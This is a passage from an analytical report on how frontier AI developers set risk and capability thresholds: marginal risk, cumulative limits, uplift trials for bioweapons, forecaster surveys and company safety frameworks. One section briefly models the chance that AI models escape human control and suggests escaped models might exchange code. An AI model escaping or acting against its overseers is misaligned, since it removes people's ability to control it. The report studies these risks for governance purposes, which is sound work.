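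Anthropic's clause no longer stands in this form. The company's first policy, in 2023, allowed it to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency" and after consulting governments. Anthropic added the broader clause in October 2024 and kept it until it rewrote the policy in February 2026. The July 2026 version separates what the company plans to do regardless of others from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic says it cannot commit to following those recommendations alone, though it expects to meet some of them anyway. It has also adopted "competitor-contingent commitments" that aim to keep it in line with the recommendations when it is confident that other relevant developers are doing the same. These stricter commitments apply only if rivals are careful, whereas under the earlier clause a careless rival could release Anthropic from a promise.

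The Indian Express' *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up* reported that, under the rewrite, Anthropic would not stop developing a model it classed as dangerous if a competitor had already released a comparable or better one. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, accused the company of breaking promises that others had relied on, and argued that this would make it harder to build trust between developers and governments. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, posted on the day of the change, someone who had pushed for it replied that earlier versions had always warned that Anthropic might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones.

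The old text only partly supports that reply, because an exception that takes effect when a rival misbehaves is narrower than a policy that makes the stricter promise conditional from the start. Anthropic wrote that the situation it feared, in which a responsible developer pauses while careless ones continue, "has not yet arisen".

A company's written policy also does not determine how it will behave. Anthropic (2026) clarified in April that it remained free to pause development whenever it thought this appropriate, even where its policy did not require it. Eadicicco (2026) reported that the company paused the general release of new advanced models in November so that safety and security measures could keep up. Such a pause may reduce risk, but competitors cannot plan around it as they could around a binding commitment.

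OpenAI's clause may change too. According to the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*, the company said in August 2026 that it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework, which contains the clause. It was still applying the framework on 1 September, when it announced in *Path to Astra* that its Astra model had reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. Google DeepMind had already narrowed its position in September 2025 by removing a line, written that February, which said that its adoption of the protocols in its own framework might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. It kept the provision on security shown in the table.

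### The case for counting only the difference

Comparisons are easier than absolute estimates. Catastrophes are rare and depend heavily on circumstances, so nobody can say with confidence whether the severe event in the invented case has a yearly probability of 1% or 0.3%. But testers can give two models the same dangerous tasks and see which does better.

This advantage is smaller than it first appears, because a limit on risk requires an absolute figure for marginal risk, which still depends on estimating the baseline. Even if testers could establish that a model makes the event 10% more likely, the increase would be 0.1 percentage points with a baseline of 1% and 0.03 points with a baseline of 0.3%.

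The effect of a company's safeguards also depends on what its competitors release. In the invented case, the model adds 0.4 points of risk a year without safeguards and 0.08 points with them. Suppose a competitor releases an equally capable model with no safeguards, which raises the total from 1% to 1.4%. If every attacker can use the competitor's model, the first company's filters no longer prevent any attacks, but they still cost money and refuse some legitimate requests from scientists.

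Anthropic extends this argument from single safeguards to whole companies. If one developer pauses to make its models safe while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace of development, and the one that paused loses its ability to do safety research and influence the outcome. The Frontier Model Forum similarly argues that a baseline fixed at a past date could hold back a careful developer while less careful ones proceed.

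### When a second model is not harmless

To use the argument responsibly, a company would have to show that its rival's model is dangerous enough, that the rival's safeguards are weaker, and that following suit would not meaningfully raise the total risk. Williams and colleagues doubt that companies can do any of this reliably. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it applied stronger protections without determining whether its own model had crossed the relevant threshold. Judging a rival's model is even harder, because published test results may not be comparable or may make the product look better than it is, and some safeguards are invisible from outside. Commercial pressure also gives a company a reason to believe that its rival is careless.

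Even with perfect information, the total stays the same only under certain conditions. For deliberate misuse, attackers must know that the more dangerous model exists, be able to switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using both models together. Williams and colleagues consider the last condition unlikely to hold, since models with different strengths can complement each other. The other two are questionable too, because a would-be attacker may never have heard of the most dangerous model, or may be unable to run it, and may try a famous chatbot instead.

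Accidents, by contrast, increase with the number of people exposed. Suppose one company's chatbot has weak safeguards and seriously harms one user in a million each year, for instance by giving bad medical advice or encouraging a delusion. With 10 million users, it would harm about 10 people a year. If a competitor with 300 million users copied those safeguards, it could harm 300 more, even though the first chatbot was already available.

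The same is true of models that might escape human control. If one model has a 1% chance of escaping, adding a second with an independent 1% chance raises the chance that at least one escapes to almost 2%. The increase would be smaller if both models were likely to fail for the same reason. It could be larger if escaped models interacted, and Williams and colleagues suggest that they might amplify each other's harmful behaviour or exchange code. The argument that withholding a model changes little is therefore strongest for misuse by well-informed attackers and weak for accidents and loss of control.

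Competitor-relative clauses can also lead companies to loosen their safeguards together. OpenAI's promise to remain more protective than the other developer partly guards against this. Two companies with that promise could not keep lowering their standards in response to each other, because each would have to stay stricter than the other. But both could follow a third company that had made no promise and settle just above its standards, so the least responsible developer would in effect set the standard for all. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an aviation company persuading a regulator that it may lower its safety measures because a competitor has caused more deaths.

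Research on dangerous viruses offers a partial precedent, since one more laboratory may add little risk if several already work with the same virus. But those laboratories are strictly regulated, so the baseline in that comparison is an enforced level of safety.

The most serious objection is that the marginal risks may all be small while the total is unacceptable. Williams and colleagues give the example of a worker exposed to asbestos at five mines, when exposure at any two is enough to cause a fatal cancer. Each mining company can truthfully say that the worker would have fallen ill without it, but some courts would still hold all five liable. The same problem can arise with two equally dangerous AI models. If attackers need only one of them, removing either changes nothing, so each has a marginal risk of zero when the baseline includes the other, even though together they add the full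 0.4 points.

Koessler and colleagues describe a version of this problem that starts before any model exists. If companies include the models they expect from competitors in the baseline, each may behave recklessly partly because it assumes the others will. Even the first company to release a dangerous model could then claim that it added no risk.

The comparison with competitors can still help a regulator decide which company's safeguards would prevent the most harm. But it cannot show that the resulting world is safe enough, because it takes everyone else's conduct as given.

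### How small increases accumulate

The invented case shows how much depends on the baseline. The severe event has a yearly probability of 1%, and a rule allows a new model to add 10% to the baseline. The rule might mean any of the following when many models arrive in succession:

- Each release may add 10% to the risk as it stands at that moment. After *n* releases, the risk is 1% × 1.1ⁿ.
- Each release may add 10% of the original baseline, or 0.1 percentage points, and nobody keeps a running total. After *n* releases, the risk is 1% + *n* × 0.1 points.
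- All releases together may add 0.1 points. The risk never exceeds 1.1%.

| Rule | Yearly risk after 10 releases | Yearly risk after 20 releases | Chance of an event in the ten years after the 20th release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of the latest baseline | 2.6% | 6.7% | 50% |
| 10% of the original baseline, no running total | 2.0% | 3.0% | 26% |
| Shared cap of 10% | 1.1% | 1.1% | 10.5% |

The last column assumes that no further models arrive and that the years are independent. Under the first rule, each release may add more than the one before. The twentieth may add 0.61 points, six times as much as the first, even though every developer has followed the same 10% limit. Five developers that each released four models a year would reach the twentieth release within a year.

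The figures for the first two rules are upper limits, and the actual totals would depend on how much the models' risks overlap. If attackers use only the most dangerous model available, twenty models that each add 0.1 points to the original baseline leave the total near 1.1%, because the attackers gain nothing from the other nineteen. Accident risks overlap much less, since every model has its own users. Under the first rule, overlap doesn't limit the risk of misuse in this way, because each new model may be more dangerous than the last, and attackers who use only the latest one still benefit from the whole accumulated increase. A moving baseline is therefore the worst choice for misuse.

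Developers could end up following something like a rule of 10% on top of the latest baseline, though none has announced one, if each asks only whether its model is much riskier than what is already available. Alaga and Chen warn that each increment may then look safe while the cumulative risk becomes unacceptable. They recommend that developers state which baseline they use, disclose more about the factors behind the risk, and prepare to reduce the cumulative risk by the time it becomes too high. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* makes the same point about exponential growth and is especially firm about open-weights models, which anyone can download and run. A company can withdraw a model it hosts but cannot recall copies that people have downloaded, so an open release that turns out to be a mistake stays in every later baseline.

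A limit on each release also rewards developers for splitting an increase into smaller ones. A developer whose new model would add 0.3 points could instead release three successive updates that add 0.1 points each, and all three would pass. A limit on the increase per year would remove this advantage for a single company, though the total would still grow with the number of companies.

The shared cap solves these problems but is much stricter than it sounds. The model in the invented case adds 0.08 points after its developer installs filters, which is below 0.1. Under a shared cap, that one model would use four-fifths of the entire industry's allowance.

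### Who would keep the total, and how to share it

A reactor operator can keep a running total of the risk added at its own plant, but an AI developer cannot do this for the whole world because it does not know how much risk its competitors add. It can at least add up the risk from its own models. In February 2026, Anthropic committed to publishing a risk report every three to six months that covers all its publicly deployed models. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, these reports must assess both overall and marginal risk. If several companies did this with the same definitions of harm and the same baseline, an outsider could begin to combine the results.

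The Frontier Model Forum is one candidate for that job. Its members already exchange information, and it has called for harmonised practices on baselines. But the members would be rationing themselves, and the forum has no authority over developers outside it. A national regulator could compel companies to report and could refuse a release, but only within its jurisdiction, and downloadable models cross borders easily. Anthropic thinks that third parties should govern all relevant frontier developers and judge their arguments for safety, with countries harmonising their standards of evidence. It suggests that auditors or standards bodies could do this under voluntary arrangements until then.

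*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), by the chief executive of Anthropic, outlines possible American legislation that includes risk assessments, outside audits, limits on the speed of AI development, and evaluators who work inside companies with access similar to employees'. These evaluators could provide much of what is needed to calculate a shared total, especially reliable information about safeguards that competitors cannot see. Someone would still have to combine their findings across companies and have the power to act on the total.

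Dividing the allowance would be as much a political decision as a technical one. If the first developers to apply could take as much as they wanted, every developer would have a reason to rush. Equal shares would be simple, but a company with one modest product would get as much as one whose models serve hundreds of millions of people. A regulator could auction shares, as governments do with some pollution permits, which would give them to the companies that valued them most. But those companies' models might not do the most good, and a rich developer could buy shares to keep others out.

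Suppose a regulator gives each of five developers 0.016 points of the 0.1 available and keeps 0.02 in reserve for newcomers and for open-weights models from abroad. One developer's existing model uses 0.012 points, and its next model would add 0.010, for a total of 0.022, which is 0.006 more than the developer's share. The developer could withdraw the old model, improve the safeguards on either model until the total fell to 0.016, or, if the rules allowed trading, buy 0.006 points from a competitor. An open-weights model would use up its points permanently, since nobody could withdraw it, so developers would have a reason to be sure of a model before releasing its weights.

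The sums in this example are easy only because the numbers are invented. Nobody can measure 0.006 percentage points of yearly risk, and simple addition would miss the extra danger when attackers use two models together. A workable account would have to record things testers can observe, such as how many models with a particular dangerous ability are available and how well their safeguards resist attack.

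## Turning a limit on risk into a capability threshold

Testers can observe what a model is able to do, but a limit on risk concerns how often people come to harm. Koessler and colleagues propose to connect the two by working backwards from the limit:

1. Set a risk threshold. If the danger already exists without AI, someone must estimate the baseline first.
2. Build a risk model, which maps the routes from a model's abilities to harm. Nobody can map every route for a general-purpose technology, so early versions may cover only a few important scenarios.
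3. Find the level of ability at which the estimated risk would exceed the threshold. Records of near misses and small-scale harm can help, and so can checking how far the answer moves when an uncertain input changes.
4. Choose safeguards that would bring the risk back under the threshold, and require them for any model with that ability.

This produces a capability threshold with safeguards attached. NRC staff worked in the same direction when they derived the guideline for large early releases.

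According to Koessler and colleagues, AI companies in 2024 mostly considered whether an ability could contribute to a catastrophe and paid less attention to how likely that was. This can make a threshold too strict, because whether an ability leads to harm also depends on attackers and defences.

### Choosing the limit

Regulators in other industries have chosen limits by looking at the risks people accept in daily life, by weighing costs against benefits or, most often, by copying another industry. Many have set the limit on any one person's risk of death at one in a million a year. They agree much less about disasters. For an accident that kills 1,000 people, Koessler and colleagues cite accepted probabilities ranging from one in a million to one in 100 billion a year.

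The limit in the invented case is a thousand times the loosest of those figures. It allows a single model to add 0.1 percentage points, or 1 in 1,000, to the yearly probability of an attack that kills more than 1,000 people. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because industrial limits often cover one installation or one kind of transport, while the invented limit covers a whole country. Still, the gap is a reason to check any limit derived from a baseline against some outside standard.

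Koessler and colleagues suspect that AI will need its own cost-benefit analysis, because no other industry offers comparable benefits. They would prefer regulators to do the analysis, since most of the harm would fall on people outside the company developing the AI.

### From an allowed increase to a largest uplift

Suppose attackers use the model in a share *u* of their attempts, and the model multiplies their chance of success by the uplift *m*. The other attempts succeed as often as before. The yearly risk becomes baseline × (1 − *u* + *u* × *m*), so the model adds:

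added risk = baseline × *u* × (*m* − 1)

If the allowed increase is a fraction *r* of the baseline, the baseline cancels out and the largest permissible uplift is 1 + *r*/*u*, where *u* is the share of attempts in which attackers use the model. If the allowed increase is 10% and attackers use the model in half of their attempts, uplift may not exceed 1.2. If safeguards cut that share to 5%, uplift may reach 3.

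The table gives the added risk in percentage points a year, for a baseline of 1% and an allowed increase of 0.1 points.

| Uplift | Model used in 50% of attempts | In 10% | In 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| 1.8 | 0.40 | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| 3 | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| 5 | 2.00 | 0.40 | 0.20 |

The model in the earlier sections, which added 0.4 points without safeguards and 0.08 with them, fits the second row. A regulator could read capability thresholds from the same table. A model with an uplift below 1.2 needs no special safeguards. If the uplift is between 1.2 and 2, the developer must keep attackers from using the model in more than 10% of attempts. For an uplift between 2 and 3, the limit is 5%. Above 3, even the stronger safeguards would not be enough.

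A regulator with a purely relative rule could set these thresholds without knowing how likely the attack is, because the baseline cancels. If the limit is an absolute figure, the regulator has to know the baseline. For example, if the limit is 0.1 percentage points but the true baseline is 0.3%, the largest uplift the limit allows at a share of one half is about 1.7, so a threshold of 1.2 would be stricter than necessary.

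### Effects missing from the formula

The formula assumes that the model doesn't change the number of attempts. A model that made nobody more skilled but led 10% more people to try would reach the limit. If attempts rose by 20% and the model also gave an uplift of 1.2 in half of them, the risk would be 1.2 × 1.1 = 1.32 times the baseline. The model would add 0.32 points, more than three times the limit.

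The number of severe events also doesn't reflect how many people each one kills. An attack that kills 100,000 people and one that kills 1,001 each count as one event, so a model could make severe attacks far deadlier without increasing the total. A regulator could instead set a series of limits that tighten as the number of deaths rises. The Dutch nuclear rule that Koessler and colleagues describe does this, requiring an accident that kills 1,000 people to be 10,000 times rarer than one that kills ten.

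The formula also assumes that the people who use the model were as likely to succeed without it as everyone else. If novices make half of all attempts but account for only 2% of the baseline risk, doubling their success rate adds 2% to the risk, not 50%. Strictly, *u* should therefore be the share of the baseline risk that comes from people who would use the model. Uplift is also undefined for someone who had no chance of succeeding without the model, because calculating it would mean dividing by zero.

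Finally, *m* applies to the whole attack, while testers usually measure single tasks. If an attack has five steps and a model makes success at each one 1.2 times as likely, the whole attack becomes about 2.5 times as likely to succeed. To keep the increase for the whole attack within 1.2 times, the model would have to raise the chance of success at each step by less than 4%.

### Why an estimate should inform the decision but not settle it

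Other industries commonly compare an estimated risk directly with the limit, without using a capability threshold. Koessler and colleagues give several reasons to want the same for AI. A limit on risk concerns the harm itself, whereas a company can set a capability threshold on an ability that turns out to be harmless. Different dangers can be measured in one unit, such as expected deaths, so that a company does not spend heavily on a small biological risk while neglecting a larger cyber one (though estimates alone would serve this purpose). The company must also act on its estimates under a limit. Developers remain free to choose their safeguards, so they can look for cheaper or better ones than a regulator would have prescribed.

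The main argument against using a risk limit directly is that risk estimates are unreliable, partly because there are few past incidents and partly because the relevant knowledge is divided. Developers know what their models can do and how people use them, while governments hold the intelligence about attackers and society's weak points. Some critics add that a general-purpose technology has too many consequences for its maker to answer for. Koessler and colleagues reply that a rule can specify which effects count, for instance harm from malicious users but not job losses. They accept that any limit involves hard value judgements, such as how much weight to give future generations, but point out that companies already make these judgements implicitly whenever they release a model.

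A limit fixed in advance stops a self-interested company from seeing its risk estimate and then deciding that this much risk is acceptable. But a company that cannot move the limit has more reason to lower the estimate. In the formula, changing *u* from 0.5 to 0.25 raises the permissible uplift from 1.2 to 1.4, and few outsiders could show that 0.25 was wrong. Regulators could make it harder to manipulate the estimates by checking them, or by requiring the company to have separate assessors estimate each stage of an attack.

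Koessler and colleagues conclude that risk thresholds should inform, but not determine, both the choice of capability thresholds and the final decision. If a risk estimate implies that a capability threshold is too lax, a company might still keep the threshold because the capability brings large benefits or because there is good reason to distrust the estimate. Comparing estimated risk directly with the limit can also show that a capability threshold has become outdated. The freedom to depart from risk estimates is more justified the poorer the estimates are, but it gives companies back some of the discretion that the limit was meant to remove, since they can nearly always find a reason to distrust an unwelcome estimate.

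### Measuring uplift with people

In May 2025, Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, which reports the models' safety tests, gave two numerical limits on uplift for biological weapons. The company estimated that an uplift of 2.8 or less would keep risk acceptable, while 5 or more would add significant risk. Of the seven developers in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025), only Anthropic had reported a trial measuring this uplift with human participants.

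Groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had basic internet resources, and the others also had a Claude model without its safeguards. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans, and the average score was 25% for the internet group, 42% for the group with Sonnet 4 and 63% for the group with Opus 4. Anthropic therefore put the uplift at 1.70 for Sonnet 4 and 2.53 for Opus 4. Every participant made critical errors. The Opus 4 uplift was below the lower limit, but Anthropic thought it was too close to rule out danger, which helps explain why it gave Opus 4 stronger protections.

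That caution was justified because the groups were tiny. The averages for the internet and Opus groups each had a margin of 13 percentage points, so the uplift could be anywhere from 1.3 (50% against 38%) to 6.3 (76% against 12%), a range that includes both limits. These figures are also ratios of marks for a written plan, and someone whose plan earns twice the marks is not necessarily twice as likely to succeed. Anthropic acknowledged that it was unsure how uplift in a test translates to the real world. In the invented case, an uplift of 2.8 would satisfy the limit only if attackers used the model in fewer than 6% of attempts.

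Anthropic has since moved away from this approach. In the system card for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026), it said that under its new policy it would put less emphasis on whether a test rules a threshold in or out, and more on an overall judgement of risk. The model had reached the top of the scale on many of the most objective tests, so the company had to rely on trends and its staff's impressions. Anthropic found it hard to be confident whether the model could significantly help people with basic training to make known weapons, and applied strong safeguards anyway.

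Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons compares a model with leading specialists. In a trial with biology PhD graduates, nobody using Mythos Preview produced a plan without critical shortcomings, while experts consistently produced largely feasible ones. As of June 2026, Anthropic still judged that Mythos 5 fell short of this standard, but called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside review of a later model, urged the company to develop new tests with third parties, run more trials with people and seek independent risk assessments. Anthropic's old limits were more precise than its measurements could support, but outsiders could at least compare results with them.

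Hong and colleagues published a much larger trial in February 2026. Active Site, a non-profit that evaluates AI in biology, gave 153 novices eight weeks in a real laboratory and randomly assigned them to use either the internet alone or the internet plus several AI models from summer 2025. Parry, Williams and colleagues report in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* that 6.6% of the internet group completed all three core tasks, compared with 5.2% of the group with AI. If the groups were about equal in size, that is five people in the internet group and four in the AI group.

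For a typical single task, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The limit of 1.2 lies well inside this interval. If the uplift for a whole attack were the same, and attackers used the model in half of their attempts, the model would reduce the yearly risk by 0.13 points at the low end of the interval and increase it by 0.81 points, eight times the allowed increase, at the high end. The trial therefore cannot establish whether these models exceed the limit, and newer models may be more helpful.

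A bigger trial of the same kind would hardly settle the question. Researchers would need about 6,000 novices in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an uplift of 1.2, at the usual level of statistical significance, when 6.6% of people succeed unaided. For an easier task that half of people complete unaided, they would need nearly 400 per group. An uplift of 3 is much easier to detect, and about 100 people per group would be enough for the hard task. Strong safeguards therefore have a second benefit. They raise the permissible uplift from 1.2 to 3, which makes it possible to check the threshold with an affordable trial.

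### Asking forecasters how much uplift matters

Even a perfect trial would only show what novices can do in a laboratory. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) argued that there were no detailed models or studies linking access to information with actual harm, and judged that the AI models then available added no meaningful risk beyond that of the internet. One way to fill the gap is to ask people with relevant knowledge to estimate probabilities.

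In 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 top generalist forecasters. They estimated the probability that people would cause an epidemic killing more than 100,000 in 2028, first without any conditions and then under various assumptions about AI. The table gives the experts' median answers.

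| Assumption | Yearly probability |
|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to carry out a difficult virology procedure | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards on AI models and mandatory screening of orders for synthetic DNA | 0.4% |

The Forecasting Research Institute describes the mitigated risk as close to the baseline, but the remaining increase of 0.1 points would still be too high under a rule that allows an increase of 10% of the baseline, or 0.03 points. An AI developer also cannot achieve this reduction in risk alone, because part of it depends on a law for companies that make DNA.

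The difference between two rows also does not measure the marginal risk of any one model. If AI matched top virologists, it would probably have advanced in other ways too, and a forecaster would take that into account.

Later findings give some reason to doubt the conditional estimates. Most participants thought that AI would not match the virologists until after 2030, but the Forecasting Research Institute and the biosecurity group SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 model had matched them by April 2025. If the experts were right about the consequences, the yearly risk should by then have been about 1.5%. But when Parry and colleagues later surveyed 77 forecasters about a slightly broader event in 2028, the median estimate was still 0.3%. The two groups contained different people, so their estimates don't strictly contradict each other, but they suggest that forecasters give less weight to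 AI passing a written test once it has happened than when it was hypothetical.

The second survey also tested the forecasters' accuracy. Before the Active Site results came out, their median forecast was that 27% of the novices with AI would complete the core tasks, about five times the true figure. Virologists were the least accurate, with a median of 40%, and the generalists known as superforecasters were the most accurate, with 16%. After learning the results, most of those who answered again either lowered their estimate of the risk of an outbreak or left it unchanged, and the median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. The middle half of the risk estimates initially ran from 0.005% to 1%, a factor of 200, but this range narrowed after people saw the results and each other's answers.

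Parry and colleagues then asked what level of risk different results from a future trial would imply. If 25% of the novices with AI succeeded, against 5% of those without, the median risk would be 0.7%. It would be 1.3% if half of the novices with AI succeeded, and 0.3% if only 5% did.

Under the formula, the forecasters' answers imply a *u* of about 0.33 for a fivefold uplift, which raises the risk from 0.3% to 0.7%, and about 0.37 for a tenfold uplift, which raises it to 1.3%. In effect, the forecasters treated roughly a third of the baseline risk as sensitive to novices' laboratory skill. On that assumption, a 10% rule would permit an uplift factor of about 1.3. The medians are rounded and rest on opinion, but they are a better basis for *u* than a made-up value of one half.

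The definition of harm matters at least as much as the choice of forecasters. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a survey from May and June 2026, the median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. If the risk is spread evenly over those years, it is about 4% a year. This estimate covers all AI systems and includes much less severe events, so no one could use it to set a limit for a single model's effect on epidemics.

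### Models that cover the whole path to harm

A full risk model divides the path to harm into stages and estimates each one. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) does this for lone attackers who try to cause an epidemic. It uses six quantities to get from the number of people with the necessary background, through their chances of success, to the number of deaths. Unlike the simple formula, it accounts for the possibility that more people will try. Righetti assumes that AI raises the share of science graduates able to do the laboratory work by 10 percentage points and also helps with planning. Without further safeguards, the yearly probability of such an epidemic then rises from 0.15% to 1.0%, and expected deaths rise from 2,000 to 14,000 a year.

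Righetti's estimates are very uncertain, with 90% intervals of 0.02% to 1.4% for the baseline and 0.15% to 13% with AI. Six experts and five superforecasters who reviewed the work gave lower medians of 0.1% for the baseline and 0.6% with AI. Both sets of central estimates still lead to the same decision. A 10% rule would allow an increase of 0.015 percentage points on Righetti's baseline and 0.01 on the reviewers'. His estimated increase is more than fifty times the allowed amount, and theirs is fifty times. A rough model is good enough when the result is this far from the limit. The weak point is the starting assumption of a 10-point improvement, since novices in the Active Site trial showed no improvement in completing the core tasks.

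*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) criticizes many cyber risk thresholds for relying only on capability tests or a narrow scenario. It recommends Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of uncertain quantities with arrows showing which ones affect others. Each quantity has a table of probabilities that depends on the quantities feeding into it. An analyst can therefore combine test results, crime data and expert opinion into an overall risk estimate, and revise it when any of them changes.

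Their case study, phishing, shows how this works. The numbers here are invented. Suppose 10% of fraudulent messages are convincing when criminals write them unaided, and 50% when they use AI. Recipients fall for 20% of convincing messages and 2% of crude ones. The success rate then rises from 3.8% to 11%, an uplift of about 2.9. If new data showed that people fall for only 10% of convincing messages, the uplift would drop to 2.1. An analyst could also add quantities for other changes, such as AI tripling the number of messages or recipients getting better filters. Jackson and colleagues do not propose a particular threshold, and building a network still requires judgement, because someone has to choose the arrows and fill in the tables where data are missing.

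*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, from the organisation SaferAI, describes a way to estimate such numbers. It pairs each uncertain quantity with an indicator of what AI models can do. Experts then estimate the quantity at several levels of the indicator, giving a best guess and a confidence interval for each. This is meant to let anyone who knows a new model's capabilities look up the risk immediately. The same estimates can be used to find the capability threshold, which is the lowest level at which the risk passes the limit. SaferAI also put the questions to a simulated panel of language models. This is cheaper than gathering specialists, but models trained on similar text may share the same mistakes, so their agreement is weak evidence.

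None of these methods can reliably distinguish a yearly risk of 1% from one of 1.1%. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) advises assessors to use coarse bands, such as powers of ten, because AI lacks the failure records used to estimate risks for reactors and aircraft. The baseline and the limit in the invented case would then fall in the same band. A regulator could still attach a response to each band, much as the NRC does with its four colours, but a limit as fine as a tenth of the baseline could serve only as a goal. The regulator would have to set the working thresholds by judgement, well below the point where anyone could measure a breach.

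## Capability thresholds in AI developers' safety frameworks

Frontier AI companies could not wait for better risk estimates, so they have set working thresholds largely by judgement. They publish these thresholds in frontier safety frameworks, such as OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework.

### One test for the model and another for its safeguards

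In most frameworks, the company promises to take certain precautions if a model reaches a certain level of ability. The Frontier Model Forum argues that this "if-then" structure suits dangers that have not yet appeared. A company need not pay for safeguards until a model is capable enough to require them, but then it has less excuse for delay.

The forum calls the level at which a model's abilities warrant a closer look an "enabling capability threshold". It calls the later test, which assesses the model with its safeguards, an "acceptable training or deployment threshold". The forum considers the scheme most useful for risks where the model adds to what existing tools allow, the harm is severe and large in scale, there is a credible path to that harm, and it could be sudden or irreversible. Companies deal with most other harms through their ordinary policies.

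OpenAI says that its Safety Advisory Group, a committee of senior staff, reviews separate reports on a model's capabilities and safeguards, assesses the residual risk, and recommends whether to deploy the model. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's leadership can approve or reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision.

Companies tend to describe dangerous abilities more concretely than adequate safeguards. Meta's example of an enabling ability is "PhD level proficiency in biology", which testers can at least try to check. For safeguards, the forum quotes OpenAI asking whether they "sufficiently minimize" the risk, Amazon whether they "appropriately mitigate" it, and Microsoft whether they "effectively reduce" potential harms. Amazon also gives an example of adequate safeguards, which is that they stop malicious people from reliably drawing out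 the ability.

In the invented case, a complete promise would be that if a model's uplift exceeds 1.2, the developer must ensure that no more than 10% of attackers' attempts to use it succeed. An outsider could in principle check both the uplift and the success rate. Without the numbers, the promise becomes "if the uplift is meaningful, the safeguards must be sufficient", which is close to what many companies have published.

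### How five developers word their thresholds

The table paraphrases the main thresholds set by four companies and Shanghai AI Laboratory, a Chinese research institute that published its framework with the consultancy Concordia AI. Each row gives the date of the wording it paraphrases.

| Developer | Threshold | Compared with | What crossing it sets off |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (April 2025), High | The model could amplify existing routes to severe harm | Existing routes to harm; for AI research, the company's researchers in 2024 | Safeguards before release |
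| OpenAI, Critical | The model could open new routes to severe harm that have no precedent | What was possible before; for AI research, the pace of 2024 | Safeguards during development as well, whether or not the company plans a release |
| Anthropic (July 2026), known weapons | The model could significantly help people with basic training to make known chemical or biological weapons | The same people without the model | Strong protections against misuse |
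| Anthropic, novel weapons | A well-funded team could use the model in place of scarce leading specialists | Those specialists, in a world with the AI of 2023 | Safeguards that Anthropic plans to adopt alone, and stricter ones that it recommends for the whole industry |
| Anthropic, AI research | AI causes a sustained doubling in the pace of AI progress | An earlier pace of progress | The same division between plans and recommendations |
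| Google DeepMind (September 2025), Critical Capability Level | The model brings a "heightened risk of severe harm" | Varies by danger; for security, other publicly available models | A recommended level of security and a choice of possible safeguards |
| Meta (February 2025), High | The model gives significant uplift towards a threat scenario but does not fully enable it | Existing tools, including other models | No release until safeguards reduce the risk to "moderate levels" |
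| Meta, Critical | The model would "uniquely enable" a threat scenario | The same | Development stops if safeguards fail, and only a few experts keep access |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory (July 2025), yellow line | Early warning of a dangerous ability | The attackers and setting assumed in each scenario | Stronger safeguards and controlled deployment |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory, red line | Intolerable risk | The same | Suspension of development or deployment |

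The companies use similar terms for different amounts of harm. OpenAI counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if the economic damage runs to hundreds of billions of dollars. xAI sets its misuse threshold at more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. An attack that killed 500 people would meet xAI's threshold but not OpenAI's. Neither company says how likely such an event must be for the risk to be too high.

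OpenAI and Anthropic both have thresholds for AI that speeds up AI research, but they set them at different levels. Anthropic's threshold is a doubling of the pace of progress. One of OpenAI's tests for its Critical threshold is a generation of improvement, such as the step from its o1 model to o3, in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, sustained for several months. A model that tripled the pace would meet Anthropic's threshold but not this OpenAI test.

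Thresholds of this kind are hard to confirm in time. If "several months" means three, a company working at five times the 2024 pace would have made fifteen months' worth of progress before it could confirm it had reached Critical. OpenAI partly addresses this with an alternative test, the arrival of a superhuman AI research agent, which might come earlier. Under either company's rule, someone would also have to separate AI's contribution from that of extra staff and chips.

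Google DeepMind generally sets a single level for each ability it tracks, so its framework gives less warning than one with two levels per ability. It ties its levels to a published security scale from RAND, a research organisation, which ranks protections by the kind of attacker they could stop from stealing a model. For models that might act against their developers' wishes, the company calls its levels "exploratory" and sets no explicit criteria for accepting the risk.

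Shanghai AI Laboratory's framework is unusual in considering the deployment setting and the source of the threat alongside the model's capabilities. The same model could therefore be in the green zone, below both lines, in one setting and in the yellow zone in another. This approach comes closer to judging risk than a pure capability threshold does, but it requires the assessor to know where the model will run and who might use it in an attack, which nobody knows when anyone can download the model's weights.

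### From definition to safeguard: OpenAI's High level for self-improvement

In November 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, its first model at the High level for AI self-improvement, meaning the ability to help build better models. By OpenAI's definition, a model reaches this level if it has the same effect as giving every OpenAI researcher in 2024 a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant.

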